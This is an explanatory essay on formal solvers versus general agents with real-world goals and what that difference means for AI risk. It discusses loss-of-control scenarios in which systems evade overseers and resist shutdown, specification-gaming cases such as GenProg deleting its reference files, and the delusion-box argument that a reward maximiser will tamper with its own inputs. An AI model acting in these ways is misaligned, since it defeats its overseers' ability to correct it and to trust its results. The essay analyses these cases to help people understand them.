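# Formal problem solvers, general agents with real-world goals, and the scope of AI risk

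## Problem solvers, agents and the dispute over the difference

A route planner takes a start, a destination and a map, and prints the quickest route. An AI agent told to get a passenger to the airport may use the same map, and even the same route-planning program, but it also has to order a taxi, order another when the driver cancels, and perhaps move the passenger to a later flight. Both are ordinary uses of AI, but they differ in what counts as success. Much of the argument about whether advanced AI is dangerous concerns how much that difference matters.

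The route planner is a solver: a program that takes a formally specified problem and returns an answer that scores well on it. A formal specification is a statement of a problem exact enough for a computer to score any candidate answer. For the planner it consists of a list of junctions, a list of the roads that join them, and a travel time for each road. The set of all situations that a problem or model can represent is its state space, which in this case means every junction where a traveller could be. (Chess has a far larger one, made up of every legal position.) The objective function is the rule that gives each candidate answer a number, which the solver tries to make high or low. If a route $r$ runs along the roads $e_1, e_2, \dots, e_n$, and road $e$ takes $t(e)$ minutes, the objective function is

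$$T(r) = t(e_1) + t(e_2) + \dots + t(e_n)$$

and the best route is the one with the lowest $T$.

Everything in that sum comes from the map. Suppose a flood closed a bridge this morning and nobody has updated the map. The planner will print a route across the bridge, and the answer will still be correct in the sense that no other route on the map has a lower $T$. The calculation does not depend on whether anyone drives the route or arrives.

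An agent is a system that repeatedly observes, chooses and acts to bring about some outcome. The airport agent has a real-world goal, meaning a goal about the world outside the program rather than a value computed inside a model. The closed bridge is a problem for this agent because a passenger stuck at the river hasn't reached the airport, regardless of what the map shows.

Computer scientists have never settled on one definition of "agent". *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) compares seven. The loosest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition also requires the system to keep acting over time, pursue its own agenda, and affect what it later senses. The last condition describes a closed loop,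 in which a system's actions change what it observes and therefore what it does next. A thermostat arguably qualifies, since it warms the room and then measures the temperature, so calling a system an agent does not imply that it is intelligent, let alone dangerous.

Researchers who study commercial products define agents more strictly. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) included a product only if it worked with little oversight, made at least three tool calls on its own from a high-level instruction, had write access to a computer, and adapted to new tasks. The last requirement concerns generality, which several of the older definitions leave out. When thinking about risk, it is better to treat generality separately.

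### Generality without action, and action without generality

A narrow system can do one kind of task, while a general one can do many kinds, including unfamiliar ones. The glossary of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes chess among its examples of a narrow task. This distinction is separate from the one between solvers and agents, since a narrow system can be an agent and a general system can be a solver. The two distinctions are easy to confuse because many of the famous narrow systems have been solvers, and the general systems that now attract most attention are agents.

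In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, Hutter (2002) described an extreme, theoretical case of a general solver, a single program that can take on any problem with a formal specification. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" here means the problem's solutions must be formally provable as correct, with provable limits on running time that a computer can work out quickly.

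Hutter's program starts from a specification of some function, which can simply be a slow program $p^*$ that computes it, and an input $x$. Three processes then share the computer. One of them, with 10% of the running time, lists every proof in a formal system of logic. Whenever a proof establishes that some program $p$ computes the same function as $p^*$ and never takes longer than a bound $t_p$, that program and its bound go on a list. Another process, also with 10%, calculates what each bound comes to for the input $x$ and keeps track of the lowest. The remaining 80% goes to running whichever program currently has the lowest bound, with an allowance of steps that doubles at each attempt, until one finishes and prints its answer. Hutter proved that the total time satisfies

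$$\text{time}(x) \le 5 \cdot t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \text{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p$$

for every program $p$ that has such a proof. Here $\text{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the bound, and $d_p$ and $c_p$ are constants that depend on $p$ but not on the input.

The result applies even to algorithms nobody has discovered, such as a possible faster way to multiply matrices. The schoolbook method needs roughly $2n^3$ steps to multiply two $n \times n$ matrices, and a faster known method needs a multiple of $n^{2.81}$. If there is an undiscovered method that needs only a multiple of $n^2 \log n$, and a proof of this exists, then Hutter's program already matches it to within a factor of five on large enough matrices.

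The algorithm is of no practical use as it stands, because its constants are, in Hutter's word, "tremendous". The constant $c_p$ more than doubles with every extra bit in the length of the proof, so a proof of only 1,000 bits pushes it above $10^{300}$ steps. The algorithm is still an excellent example, because it handles every problem that meets its conditions and yet only prints an output. It has no sensors and no means of affecting anything. Hutter writes that the theorem "does not help at all" with poorly specified problems. "Get the passenger to the airport" is poorly specified in this sense, because it gives no function for the proofs to be about. The algorithm is general only over problems that somebody has already formalised, and formalising a problem is often the hard part of practical work.

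A system can be both general and able to act. Hutter also developed AIXI, a mathematical theory of a general agent that learns and acts in any environment a computer could simulate. Nobody can run AIXI either. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that it is uncomputable and serves as a theoretical benchmark.

A trading program, by contrast, has narrow abilities but acts directly on the world. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast an AI financial adviser that can only recommend trades with one that executes transactions worth millions of dollars. The forecasting code in the two could be identical, but the second program's orders shift prices, and the new prices feed into its next orders. Although it cannot write a letter or plan a journey, it can lose a great deal of money before anyone intervenes.

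### Four questions to ask of a system

Given how loosely people use the word, asking whether something "is an agent" tends not to get very far. Four narrower questions do better:

1. How many kinds of task can the system handle?
2. Is its objective a value computed in a model, or does it concern the world?
3. Does its output act directly, or does a person have to act on it?
4. Does it run in a closed loop over time?

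| System | Kinds of task | Objective | Acts directly? | Closed loop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess engine | One | Computed in a model (the rules of chess) | No, it displays a move | Only within the game |
| Route planner | One | Computed in a model (the map) | No, a driver follows the route or ignores it | No |
| Self-driving car | A few, all to do with driving | Both: computed scores for possible paths, in the service of a safe arrival | Yes | Yes |
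| Trading program | One | Both: a computed forecast, in the service of actual profit | Yes, within the market | Yes |
| Protein-structure predictor | A few related ones | Computed in a model (a predicted shape) | No | No |
| Chat model | Many | Set by a request in ordinary words, which may or may not concern the world | No, a reader has to act on the text | Only through the conversation |
| Language-model agent | Many | Usually concerns the world, though users also set it formal tasks | Yes, through its tools | Yes |

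A language-model agent, in the bottom row, is a general language model run in a loop with tools such as a command line or a browser. One example is Claude Code, made by the AI company Anthropic. Staufer and colleagues excluded tools that only write code, but they included Claude Code, which is marketed as a coding agent, because it can do general-purpose work through code.

Several of the entries are debatable. A chess engine is in a feedback loop of a kind, since its moves change the positions it faces next, but those effects stay within the game. A navigation app that recalculates after a missed turn is also in a loop, one that includes the driver. Bengio and colleagues class AlphaFold 3, which predicts protein structures, as general-purpose AI because people can adapt such models to neighbouring tasks, such as predicting how proteins interact. Under a definition that requires many kinds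 of task, including unfamiliar ones, it is closer to the narrow end. Generality is a matter of degree, and little depends on exactly where the line between narrow and general systems is drawn.

The question about objectives is the messiest of the four. A self-driving car's software scores possible paths for risk, discomfort and time, and picks one that scores well. The software is a solver working on a model. But the car as a whole has to deliver a passenger down an actual street, and the passenger will judge it by that. An agent can therefore contain a solver, and most useful agents probably do.

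Kasirzadeh and Gabriel draw up similar profiles, grading systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (how much a system can affect its environment, and how consequential that environment is), goal complexity and generality. The grades are their own judgements rather than measurements, and the language models among their examples are now old. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, gets 3 for autonomy, 1 for efficacy, 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 language model, gets 3, 3, 4 and 3 when it has tools. The two have the same grade for autonomy, but the moves AlphaGo picks without human help can affect only the outcome of a game on a simulated board. How much a system does unsupervised is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to how much harm it could do. A Waymo self-driving car gets 4, 4, 4 and 2, which is higher than the language model on efficacy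 and lower on generality.

The same authors observe that one model can have very different profiles, depending on its surroundings and the tools developers attach to it. Each row of the table therefore describes a model in a particular setup. A developer who gives a chat model a browser and a command line and lets it run in a loop has moved it down a row without changing the model.

### Catastrophic risk, and why the argument is usually about agents

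California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's most advanced models will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. According to an analysis of the bill for the California Assembly, the harm must also arise from a single incident involving one of a list of acts. The list includes expert-level assistance, which a chat model can give to a malicious user without acting on anything itself, so a catastrophe in this sense does not require an agent. Writers on AI safety often use the term more loosely for something larger, loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as general-purpose AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. Some of the experts they cite consider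 human extinction a plausible result, while others consider the whole scenario implausible.

Loss of control is usually described as something agents cause. A system would have to carry out long plans, evade the people overseeing it and prevent them from shutting it down, and a program that prints one answer and stops does none of these things. Staufer and colleagues add that chatbots often do harm through users who act on their output, while agents can do harm directly. The theoretical worry also relies on instrumental convergence, the claim that many different goals give reasons for the same means, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, which applies only to systems with goals. The title of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) reflects this focus on agents, and the paper proposes a non-agentic "Scientist AI" as a safer path. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus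 on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise points to early signs that highly autonomous, general-purpose, goal-directed systems are an imminent concern.

The quality of the evidence is a separate question. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and rated loss of control "weakly plausible". They used this rating to grade the quality and direction of the evidence, not to give a probability. The evidence was weak mostly because of the tests, many of which used artificial settings that may not carry over to real use. The systems tested also dated from mid-2025 or earlier.

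Writers on AI risk debated the distinction between solvers and agents in 2012 and 2013. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, had proposed building general AI as a tool that displays its results, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Singularity Institute had replied that such a tool would share many of an agent's difficulties. The distinction matters again because a single language model can now act as both, writing a proof for a computer to check in one session and running commands on a company's servers in the next.

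## How a solver works on a formally defined problem

Aiming a cannon is a small problem that has all the parts of the larger ones. The gunner chooses the elevation of the barrel, physics determines where the ball lands, and the distance from there to the target measures how good the choice was. In general form, a solver looks for the $x$ that gives the best value of

$$f(x) = h(g(x))$$

where $x$ is a candidate answer, $g$ is a model that predicts what would happen if someone adopted it, and $h$ is a rule that scores the prediction. Together they make up the objective function $f$. Writing it this way just separates the prediction from the judgement.

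If a ball leaves the barrel at 100 metres per second and meets no air resistance, its landing distance $g(x)$ is about $1020 \sin 2x$ metres. For a target 800 metres away, $h$ can be the size of the miss, which the solver tries to minimise. School algebra is a good enough solver here, and it gives two elevations with a miss of zero, 25.8° and 64.2°. If a 200-metre hill stands halfway to the target, the low shot hits it, because that shot never rises above 97 metres, while the high shot clears it. But $g$ doesn't include the hill, so $f$ still has the same value for both shots.

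Few useful problems can be solved with algebra, so most solvers generate candidates, score them, and use the scores to decide what to try next. For the self-driving car's path planner, $x$ is a path, $g$ is a driving simulator, and $h$ is the rule that scores the simulated drive.

Programmers usually write the solver and the objective function as separate pieces of software. The solver passes an $x$ to the function and gets a number back, so it doesn't need to contain any facts about guns or roads. Because the two are separate, one solver can serve many problems, and an engineer can replace a bad model without changing the search. The two can also differ in quality, so a solver may be far better than any person at maximizing a function that describes the world badly.

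### Finding a route by hand

*A Formal Basis for the Heuristic Determination of Minimum Cost Paths* (Hart, Nilsson and Raphael, 1968) described a search method called A* (pronounced "A star") and illustrated it with cities joined by roads. A map with four junctions is small enough to work through on paper. A traveller wants to get from S to G. The road from S to A takes 2 minutes, S to B takes 4, A to G takes 6, and B to G takes 3.

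A* also needs an estimate of the time remaining from each junction. For distances, Hart, Nilsson and Raphael suggest the straight line to the goal, since no road can be shorter than that. Suppose that dividing the straight line by the top speed gives 6 minutes from S, 4 from A, 3 from B and, of course, 0 from G. For each junction $n$ that it reaches, the program calculates

$$\text{total}(n) = \text{time so far}(n) + \text{estimated time remaining}(n)$$

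(Most textbooks call these two parts $g$ and $h$, which are not the $g$ and $h$ of the cannon problem.) The program keeps a list of junctions that it has reached but not yet explored. It repeatedly takes the one with the lowest total and "expands" it, which means following every road out of it and working out totals for the junctions at the other end.

| Step | Junction taken | Waiting list afterwards |
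|---|---|---|
| 1 | S | A: 2 + 4 = 6; B: 4 + 3 = 7 |
| 2 | A | B: 7; G by way of A: 8 + 0 = 8 |
| 3 | B | G by way of B: 7 + 0 = 7 |
| 4 | G | The program stops and returns S–B–G, 7 minutes |

After step 2 the program has a complete route, S–A–G, which takes 8 minutes. It continues because A* stops only when the goal has the lowest total on the list, and B's total is 7. This means that a route through B might take as little as 7 minutes, and one does.

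Hart, Nilsson and Raphael proved that A* always finds the best route if the estimates are never too high. Suppose the program were about to stop with a slower route. Some junction on the best route would still be on the waiting list, with the correct time so far. Because its estimate is not too high, its total would be at most the time of the best route, and therefore lower than the total of the slower route. The program always takes the lowest total, so it would take that junction before stopping.

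The guarantee no longer holds if an estimate is too high. If someone enters 5 for B instead of 3, B's total becomes 9, the program takes G at 8, and the traveller gets the slower route. Estimates that are too low only add computing time. If the map also had a village, C, 3 minutes from S in the wrong direction and an estimated 9 minutes from G, its total would be 12 and the program would never expand it. If every estimate were zero, C's total would be 3, and the program would expand C before B.

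The program can improve its score only by choosing a different route. Widening the road from S to B so that it took 1 minute instead of 4 would cut the best time from 7 minutes to 4, but the travel times are inputs, and no candidate answer includes changing them. The graph also doesn't contain the traveller, the computer, or the switch that turns the computer off. Switching the computer off halfway would stop the program from finding the best route, but no route on the list scores better by preventing the shutdown, because a route is only a sequence of junctions.

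### Looking ahead in chess

A chess engine searches in a similar way, except that an opponent chooses every second step. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) lists everything that can differ between one chess position, or state, and another: where every piece stands, whose turn it is, whether the kings and rooks have moved (which affects castling), what the last move was (which affects a special pawn capture), and how many moves the players have made since the last capture or pawn move (which can lead to a draw). Shannon left out only the rule about repeated positions, for simplicity.

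In principle a computer could play chess perfectly by following every line to the end of the game and working backwards, but Shannon calculated that this would take far too long. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move by each side gives roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about $10^{120}$. A machine that examined a million lines every second would need more than $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move.

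His alternative was to look a few moves ahead and then score the resulting position $P$ with a formula. Its main part is

$$v(P) = \sum_i w_i \, (n_i - m_i)$$

Here $n_i$ is the number of pieces of type $i$ that White has, $m_i$ is the number that Black has, and $w_i$ is the value of one such piece: 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or a knight, and 1 for a pawn. Smaller terms subtract points for weak pawns and add points for freedom of movement. To account for checkmate, the king is worth 200 points, so that losing it outweighs everything else combined.

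In Shannon's example, White has three possible moves and Black has three replies to each. White can't assume that Black will blunder, so each move is worth only as much as the position after Black's best reply. The three moves are worth +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. This procedure is called minimax because it takes the maximum of a set of minimums. In $f(x) = h(g(x))$, $x$ is White's move, $g$ gives the position at the end of the line if both sides choose well, and $h$ scores that position.

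Stockfish, a free chess engine, is a much stronger program built on the same plan. It saves a lot of work by ignoring lines that cannot affect the choice. Once it has found that Shannon's first move is worth +1 and that one reply to the second leads to −7, it can skip the other replies to the second move. Black already has a reply that makes that move worse than the first, so it doesn't matter whether Black has a better one. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, gives the same answer as full minimax. Stockfish also uses riskier shortcuts, which drop lines that merely look unpromising.

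Stockfish also shows that a solver's search is separate from its scoring. According to *Syzygy tablebases*, a page of Stockfish's documentation, the program used to have both a hand-written scoring formula and a neural network, and the same search could use the values from either. In August 2023 the developers removed the formula, which was about 250 points weaker than the network on chess's Elo rating scale. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026 with a network trained on hundreds of billions of positions, gained up to 44 Elo points over its predecessor.

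The score can mislead the search even in chess. Suppose White's queen captures Black's, and Black can recapture on the next move. A program that stops searching after White's capture scores White as a queen ahead. Searching deeper doesn't fix this on its own, because the program may find another line where the last move it searches is a capture. Shannon concluded that his formula was valid only in quiet positions. Stockfish's glossary, *General terms*, describes the modern solution, which is to run an extra search at the end of the main one so that the engine scores only positions without a winning tactical move.

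The engine can improve its score only by picking a different legal move. A human player might stare at an opponent or wait for a tired one to make a mistake, but Shannon's five kinds of data include none of this. More computing power would let the engine search further down the same tree of moves, but the player's bank account and the computer's power supply are not in that tree at any depth.

The off switch deserves a closer look, because an engine does play better with more time. python-chess' *UCI engine communication*, the documentation of a library that lets other programs run chess engines, lists two relevant commands, "stop", which ends the calculation, and "quit", which closes the engine. Both come from outside. Somebody who sends "stop" early may well get a worse move, so in one sense the engine "would benefit" from ignoring the command. But the search compares moves by the positions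 they lead to, and every one of those positions is the same whether or not the engine is still running. To prefer a move that kept it running, the program would need a state space that included the running of the program. (A language model that plays chess with access to a command line has more options, since it may be able to reach the files that hold the game.)

### A cure for cancer, as a formal problem

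Unlike route-finding and chess, most things people want do not come with a ready-made state space. In one example from the debates of 2012 and 2013, someone who owns a powerful, general solver types "cure cancer" into it, and the computer prints an error message because it has no such command. A solver needs an $x$ to vary and an $f$ to score it, and "cure cancer" specifies neither. Until a person provides both, the solver has no goal and no set of possibilities for a goal to apply to.

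To get anywhere, someone has to build a model of human cells, both healthy and cancerous. The model will be crude, because a cell contains too much chemistry to simulate in full. Next comes the choice of what may vary, namely which chemicals enter the model. Last comes a score, for example

$$f(x) = \text{share of cancer cells badly disrupted} \times \text{share of healthy cells not badly disrupted}$$

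Water scores $0 \times 1 = 0$ because it disrupts no cancer cells, and bleach scores $1 \times 0 = 0$ because it spares no healthy ones. A chemical that disrupts 90% of the cancer cells and spares 95% of the healthy ones scores $0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. The solver searches for the chemical with the highest score. Working out how to manufacture it is another formal problem, and someone has to set up the model and score for that problem too.

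This program can go badly wrong because of what its model leaves out. The chemical that scores 0.855 might stop the heart, for instance, since the model contains cells but no heart. This is the same kind of failure as in the example of the cannon and the hill. People sometimes compare AI to a genie that grants wishes too literally, and imagine it curing cancer by killing all the patients. That comparison doesn't fit this program, which never receives a wish and has no patients in its model, and it wouldn't help anyone predict that the chemical might stop the heart.

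A reasonable objection is that this makes finding a cure look too easy. The hard part of medical research is often coming up with a promising idea, and a solver can only choose from the candidates its domain allows. The domain has to be wide enough to include the cure but small enough for the search to reach it. One can reply that generating candidates is also a kind of search, and that the real bottleneck is computing power. But a more accurate model makes that bottleneck worse. If a crude simulation takes one second per chemical and a detailed one takes a day, the crude one can test 86,400 times as many chemicals in the same period. Part of the dispute is also about biology, such as how much chemists still don't know about proteins, and arguments about solvers can't settle that part.

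Hospitals and power stations are outside this program's problem because of how $g$ and the range of $x$ are defined, not because of the solver. If someone put a whole city into $g$ and let $x$ range over actions in that city, the same software would have a very different problem to solve.

### When the best score comes from a mistake

Computer scientists have often seen solvers return absurd results. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 examples from researchers who use evolutionary methods, which copy candidate solutions, change the copies at random, and let the high scorers produce more of the next generation. The editors chose the stories from 90 submissions as a sort of "greatest hits", so the collection shows in detail how such results happen, but we can't use it to estimate how often they happen in ordinary use.

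In 1997 Robert Feldt used evolution to design software for stopping aircraft as they land on a carrier. The aircraft hooks a cable attached to two drums, and the software varies the pressure on the drums. Feldt expected the problem to be hard, but near-perfect solutions appeared almost at once, even for heavy bombers. In the simulator, a number too large for its space in memory rolled over to zero. The search had found ways of braking with so much force that the simulator sometimes recorded the force as zero. It then calculated no stress on the aircraft or its pilot and gave the landing a perfect score.

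A simulator can also fail without any arithmetic error. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots in a program that advanced time in small steps but, to save computation, took larger steps for robots with fewer cells. The search produced robots with only a few cells. The bottom of such a robot sank into the ground between steps, before the program detected a collision. The program then pushed it back out, which added energy that a real collision would not. The robots vibrated across the floor at a good speed, but this method would not move a physical robot at all. To fix the problem, the researchers raised the minimum size, adjusted the time steps and increased the damping on contact with the ground.

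Fixing one error may only expose another. William Punch and a group of physicists searched for low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using a model of interatomic forces that the physicists had vetted carefully. The search put all the atoms at the same point. When the physicists asked why the algorithm had broken the laws of physics, Punch's team replied, "Why did your physics model not catch that edge condition?" The physicists patched the model, but the search then found low-energy results that broke a different law, and the physicists ended the collaboration.

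In each of these cases $g$ made a false prediction. Even when the prediction is right, the score can fail to measure what the designer wanted, as when Peter Krcah tried to evolve creatures that jump. His program scored creatures by how far the block that started lowest got from the ground. Although the simulated physics was sensible, the search produced tall poles that toppled over and swung their feet into the air instead of jumping.

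A model that is nearly always right can still be unsafe to optimise, because the search picks out the options that the model overrates. Suppose a solver uses a model to score a million chemicals, and the model is accurate for all but one in 10,000. It wrongly gives those 100 chemicals a perfect score of 1, while the highest accurate score is 0.9. A chemical picked at random would almost certainly have an accurate score, but the top 100 chemicals in the solver's ranking would all be errors. A stronger solver makes this worse, because it is more likely to find the rare errors.

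Whether such an answer does any harm depends on what people do with it. Nobody can put several carbon atoms in one place, so that answer was merely useless. Another search in the collection designed a lens system that beat earlier designs by a factor of two, but one lens was over 20 metres thick, so anyone who read the design would have rejected it. A builder who copied Cheney's vibrating robots would have lost some time and materials. But Feldt's braking software, if installed on a ship, might have applied that enormous force to an aircraft with a pilot inside.

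The most important safeguard is to check the answer against something other than the model that produced it. Running Feldt's controller through the same simulator again would have given it the same perfect score. Feldt looked further because the results were suspiciously good, but an exploit that only made a mediocre brake look decent might not have aroused suspicion. For a drug, laboratory and animal tests provide independent checks because a living body does not share the cell model's errors, though these tests can still miss harm that takes years to appear or affects few people. The risk is greatest when the flaw is hard to see and people act on the answer quickly or on a large scale. Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to look regularly at simulated solutions, not only at their scores, and to search deliberately for ways a design could be exploited.

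One story in the collection complicates the claim that a solver can't affect anything outside its state space. GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to it. In one experiment, it scored each candidate by how closely the candidate's output matched the correct output, which the researchers had stored in text files. After several generations, many clearly broken programs had perfect scores. One of them had deleted the files, and with nothing left to compare against, the scoring code gave full marks to that program and its peers. This could happen because the candidates were programs, and GenProg had to run them on a real computer to score them. GenProg itself had no representation of the files and no plan to delete them. Computing $g$ meant running the candidate rather than predicting what it would do, as it does in searches that score their candidates on physical hardware.

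## How a solver becomes an agent, and what a goal about the world adds

In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described a search that used real electronics to look for an oscillator, a circuit whose output rises and falls in a steady rhythm. Oscillators normally use capacitors to set that rhythm, but this search had only transistors and a board of programmable switches to connect them. For each candidate, a computer set the switches, measured the output and scored it. Some of the high scorers were radio receivers. The copper tracks on the board acted as an aerial and picked up signals from computers elsewhere in the laboratory, and the circuit amplified these into the kind of wave that the scoring rule rewarded.

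A simulator would probably not have produced this result, because nobody who simulates a few transistors also simulates the computers across the room. The search measured a real circuit, so the equipment around it could affect the result. The search was still narrow, because each candidate was a setting of the switches, and no setting could have moved a computer closer to the board to strengthen the signal.

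Turning a solver into a general agent with a real-world goal takes three steps. Engineers connect it to sensors and motors so that it can act and observe the results, they make its objective refer to the world, and, in today's general agents, they give the goal in ordinary words to a trained model. The third step turned out to avoid much of the difficulty of the second.

### Closing the loop

The path planner in a self-driving car is only a solver, which looks for the path with the lowest penalty in a driving model. To make a car that drives itself, engineers add sensors such as cameras, a model-updater (a program that revises the driving model to match the sensor readings), and actuators (the motors that steer and brake). Many times a second, the car reads the sensors, updates the model, searches for the best path, and follows the first fraction of a second of that path.

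Suppose a cyclist pulls out ahead. On the next cycle the model contains a cyclist, the old path has an enormous penalty, and the search returns a path that brakes. The solver hasn't changed. It has received a new problem, which its earlier answers partly determined by putting the car where it is.

The car is now an agent, and it acts on its mistakes before anyone can review them. But its objective is still a number computed in the driving model, so if mud on a camera hides a cyclist, a path straight through the cyclist scores well.

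The planner doesn't seek out mud to block its cameras, even though a car that can't see hazards would record lower penalties. The search compares paths within the model as it stands, and a cyclist already in the model stays on the simulated road even if a path goes through a puddle that would dirty the lens. To choose the puddle for that reason, the program would need a model that included its own cameras and a score that depended on their future readings.

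### Making the objective refer to the world

Writers on AI risk often use the example of a machine that maximises the number of paperclips. One contributor to *Using computers to find a cure*, a 2013 discussion on the forum LessWrong, described how to write this objective for a simulator, where it is easy. The simulator has simple Newtonian physics and an endless supply of steel wire from a spool, a paperclip is a piece of wire bent into a certain shape, and the solver looks for the machine movements that bend the most clips with the least electricity. The same contributor complained that people on the forum talked constantly about an AI's "utility function", the rule for scoring how good each outcome is, without saying what it was a function of. In the simulated factory it is a function of the simulator's state, but it is much less obvious what it would be a function of for a machine meant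 to maximise real paperclips.

An agent that learns will sometimes replace its model of the world, and a goal written in the old model's terms may have no meaning in the new one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, called this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the set of things a model contains. For example, an agent might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If it then adopts a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, it can't tell whether the room is warm enough until something translates the goal into the new model's terms.

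De Blanc tried out a translation method on a very small case. An agent believes that it is in a corridor of four squares, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The method looks for a table $\phi$ that gives, for each state $s$ of the new model, the probability that it corresponds to each state $s'$ of the old one. The new utility function is then

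$$U_{\text{new}}(s) = \sum_{s'} \phi(s' \mid s)\, U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

To judge a table, the method translates a state into the old model, predicts the effect of a move there, translates the result back, and measures how far that result is from the new model's own prediction. It does the same in the other direction and also compares what the agent would see. In the best of ten runs, the two ends of the new corridor matched the ends of the old one, and the middle square was split about evenly between the old second and third squares. So the agent should still go to the right-hand end, as most people would expect. If its goal had been the old second square, the same table would give the new second square a utility of 1 and the middle square about 0.5. That seems a reasonable guess, but the original goal doesn't determine whether it is right.

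De Blanc called the method ad hoc and said that it would take too much computation for large models. Paperclips would be far harder to handle than corridors, because a formal definition would have to cover plastic clips, broken clips, and clips too small to hold paper, in every model of physics the agent might adopt. People manage without such a definition. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) suggest in *Embedded Agency* that this is because everything people value exists only in high-level models, which contain things like tables and chairs, so our values can survive even a radical change in our theory of physics. An agent could perhaps keep a high-level model too, but it would need a way to translate between the levels and resolve conflicts between them.

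### An agent inside its own model

Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI avoids the translation problem because its goal concerns only its inputs. At each step it receives an observation $o$ and a numerical reward $r$, and it tries to make the rewards add up to as much as possible. Demski and Garrabrant give its rule for choosing the action $a_k$ at step $k$, with $m$ as the last step:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \dots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \dots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \dots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

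The formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a computer program that might be the environment, $U$ is a universal computer that runs it, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum covers every program that fits a given history of actions, observations and rewards, and it halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. The square brackets contain the sum of the rewards from now until the end. The alternating maximums and sums work like Shannon's minimax, except that the agent averages over what the environment might do rather than assuming the worst.

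AIXI is uncomputable, while every $q$ is a program, so no environment that AIXI can consider contains AIXI. Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to Alexei, who plays a video game from outside with a screen and a controller, and contrast him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change. Emmy is made of the same material as everything else, and she is too small to hold a complete model of a world that includes her. For a real machine, this would matter as soon as anything affected its hardware. Someone in the 2013 discussion pointed out that an AI that doesn't represent all of its parts as physical objects cannot predict what happens when they are damaged.

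Adding the agent to the model creates new problems. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take either a $5 bill or a $10 bill and is supposed to get as much money as possible. It has access to its own program, and it searches for a proof of a sentence of the form "if I take the $5 I get $x$, and if I take the $10 I get $y$", with $x$ larger than $y$. It takes the $5 if it finds such a proof and the $10 otherwise. This procedure seems safe because no such sentence should be provable.

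But consider the sentence "if I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing". If it had a proof, the agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because logicians count an "if" sentence as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent wouldn't take the $10. So if the sentence has a proof, it is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove this about a sentence can also prove the sentence itself. Given enough time, the agent therefore finds the proof and takes the $5.

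Demski and Garrabrant admit that the example is slightly rigged, since it makes $5 the choice that a proof triggers, but the difficulty behind it is more general. A chess engine can work out what follows from each legal move without knowing which one it will play. An agent that can deduce its own choice, however, has to make sense of "what if I did something else?" when it already knows that it won't.

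Theorists have made some progress. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains that guarantees for AIXI also lapse when its environment contains another AIXI, which makes the environment uncomputable. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examined the most obvious repair, which is to have the agent predict its own actions by the same rules as its observations. They proved that, for some sequences of actions, this agent fails to learn even a world where its reward is just its last action. They don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence. It does learn every deterministic environment if its probabilities are rescaled in a standard way. Wyeth and Hutter prefer a version that uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about other machines like itself and gives random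 answers where a definite one would cause a contradiction. This lets the agent's model include agents like itself, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

Engineers can still build agents that represent themselves roughly. A warehouse robot has a model of its own arm and battery, and a language-model agent can list the programs running on a computer and work out that one of them is running the agent itself. But no existing theory lets anyone prove what such an agent will do.

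### Tampering with the measure of success

Another weakness of a goal about inputs is that the agent may be able to change the inputs. Ring and Orseau studied this in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011) using an imaginary device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors and changes the observations however the agent specifies. A practical equivalent would be a robot that can play a recording into its own camera.

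For an agent that maximises reward, the argument takes a few lines. Let $P$ be the probability, in the agent's estimate, that the box exists, and let $\bar r$ be the average reward that it expects without using the box, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the agent sets the box to show a reward of 1 forever, it can expect at least $P$. If it leaves the box alone, it can expect at most $P\bar r + (1 - P)$, even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would pay the full reward every time. Using the box is therefore better once

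$$P > \frac{1}{2 - \bar r}$$

If the average honest reward is 0.5, the probability $P$ must be above two thirds, and if it is 0.9, $P$ must be above about 91%. Exploration can bring $P$ as close to 1 as necessary, so the agent eventually uses the box.

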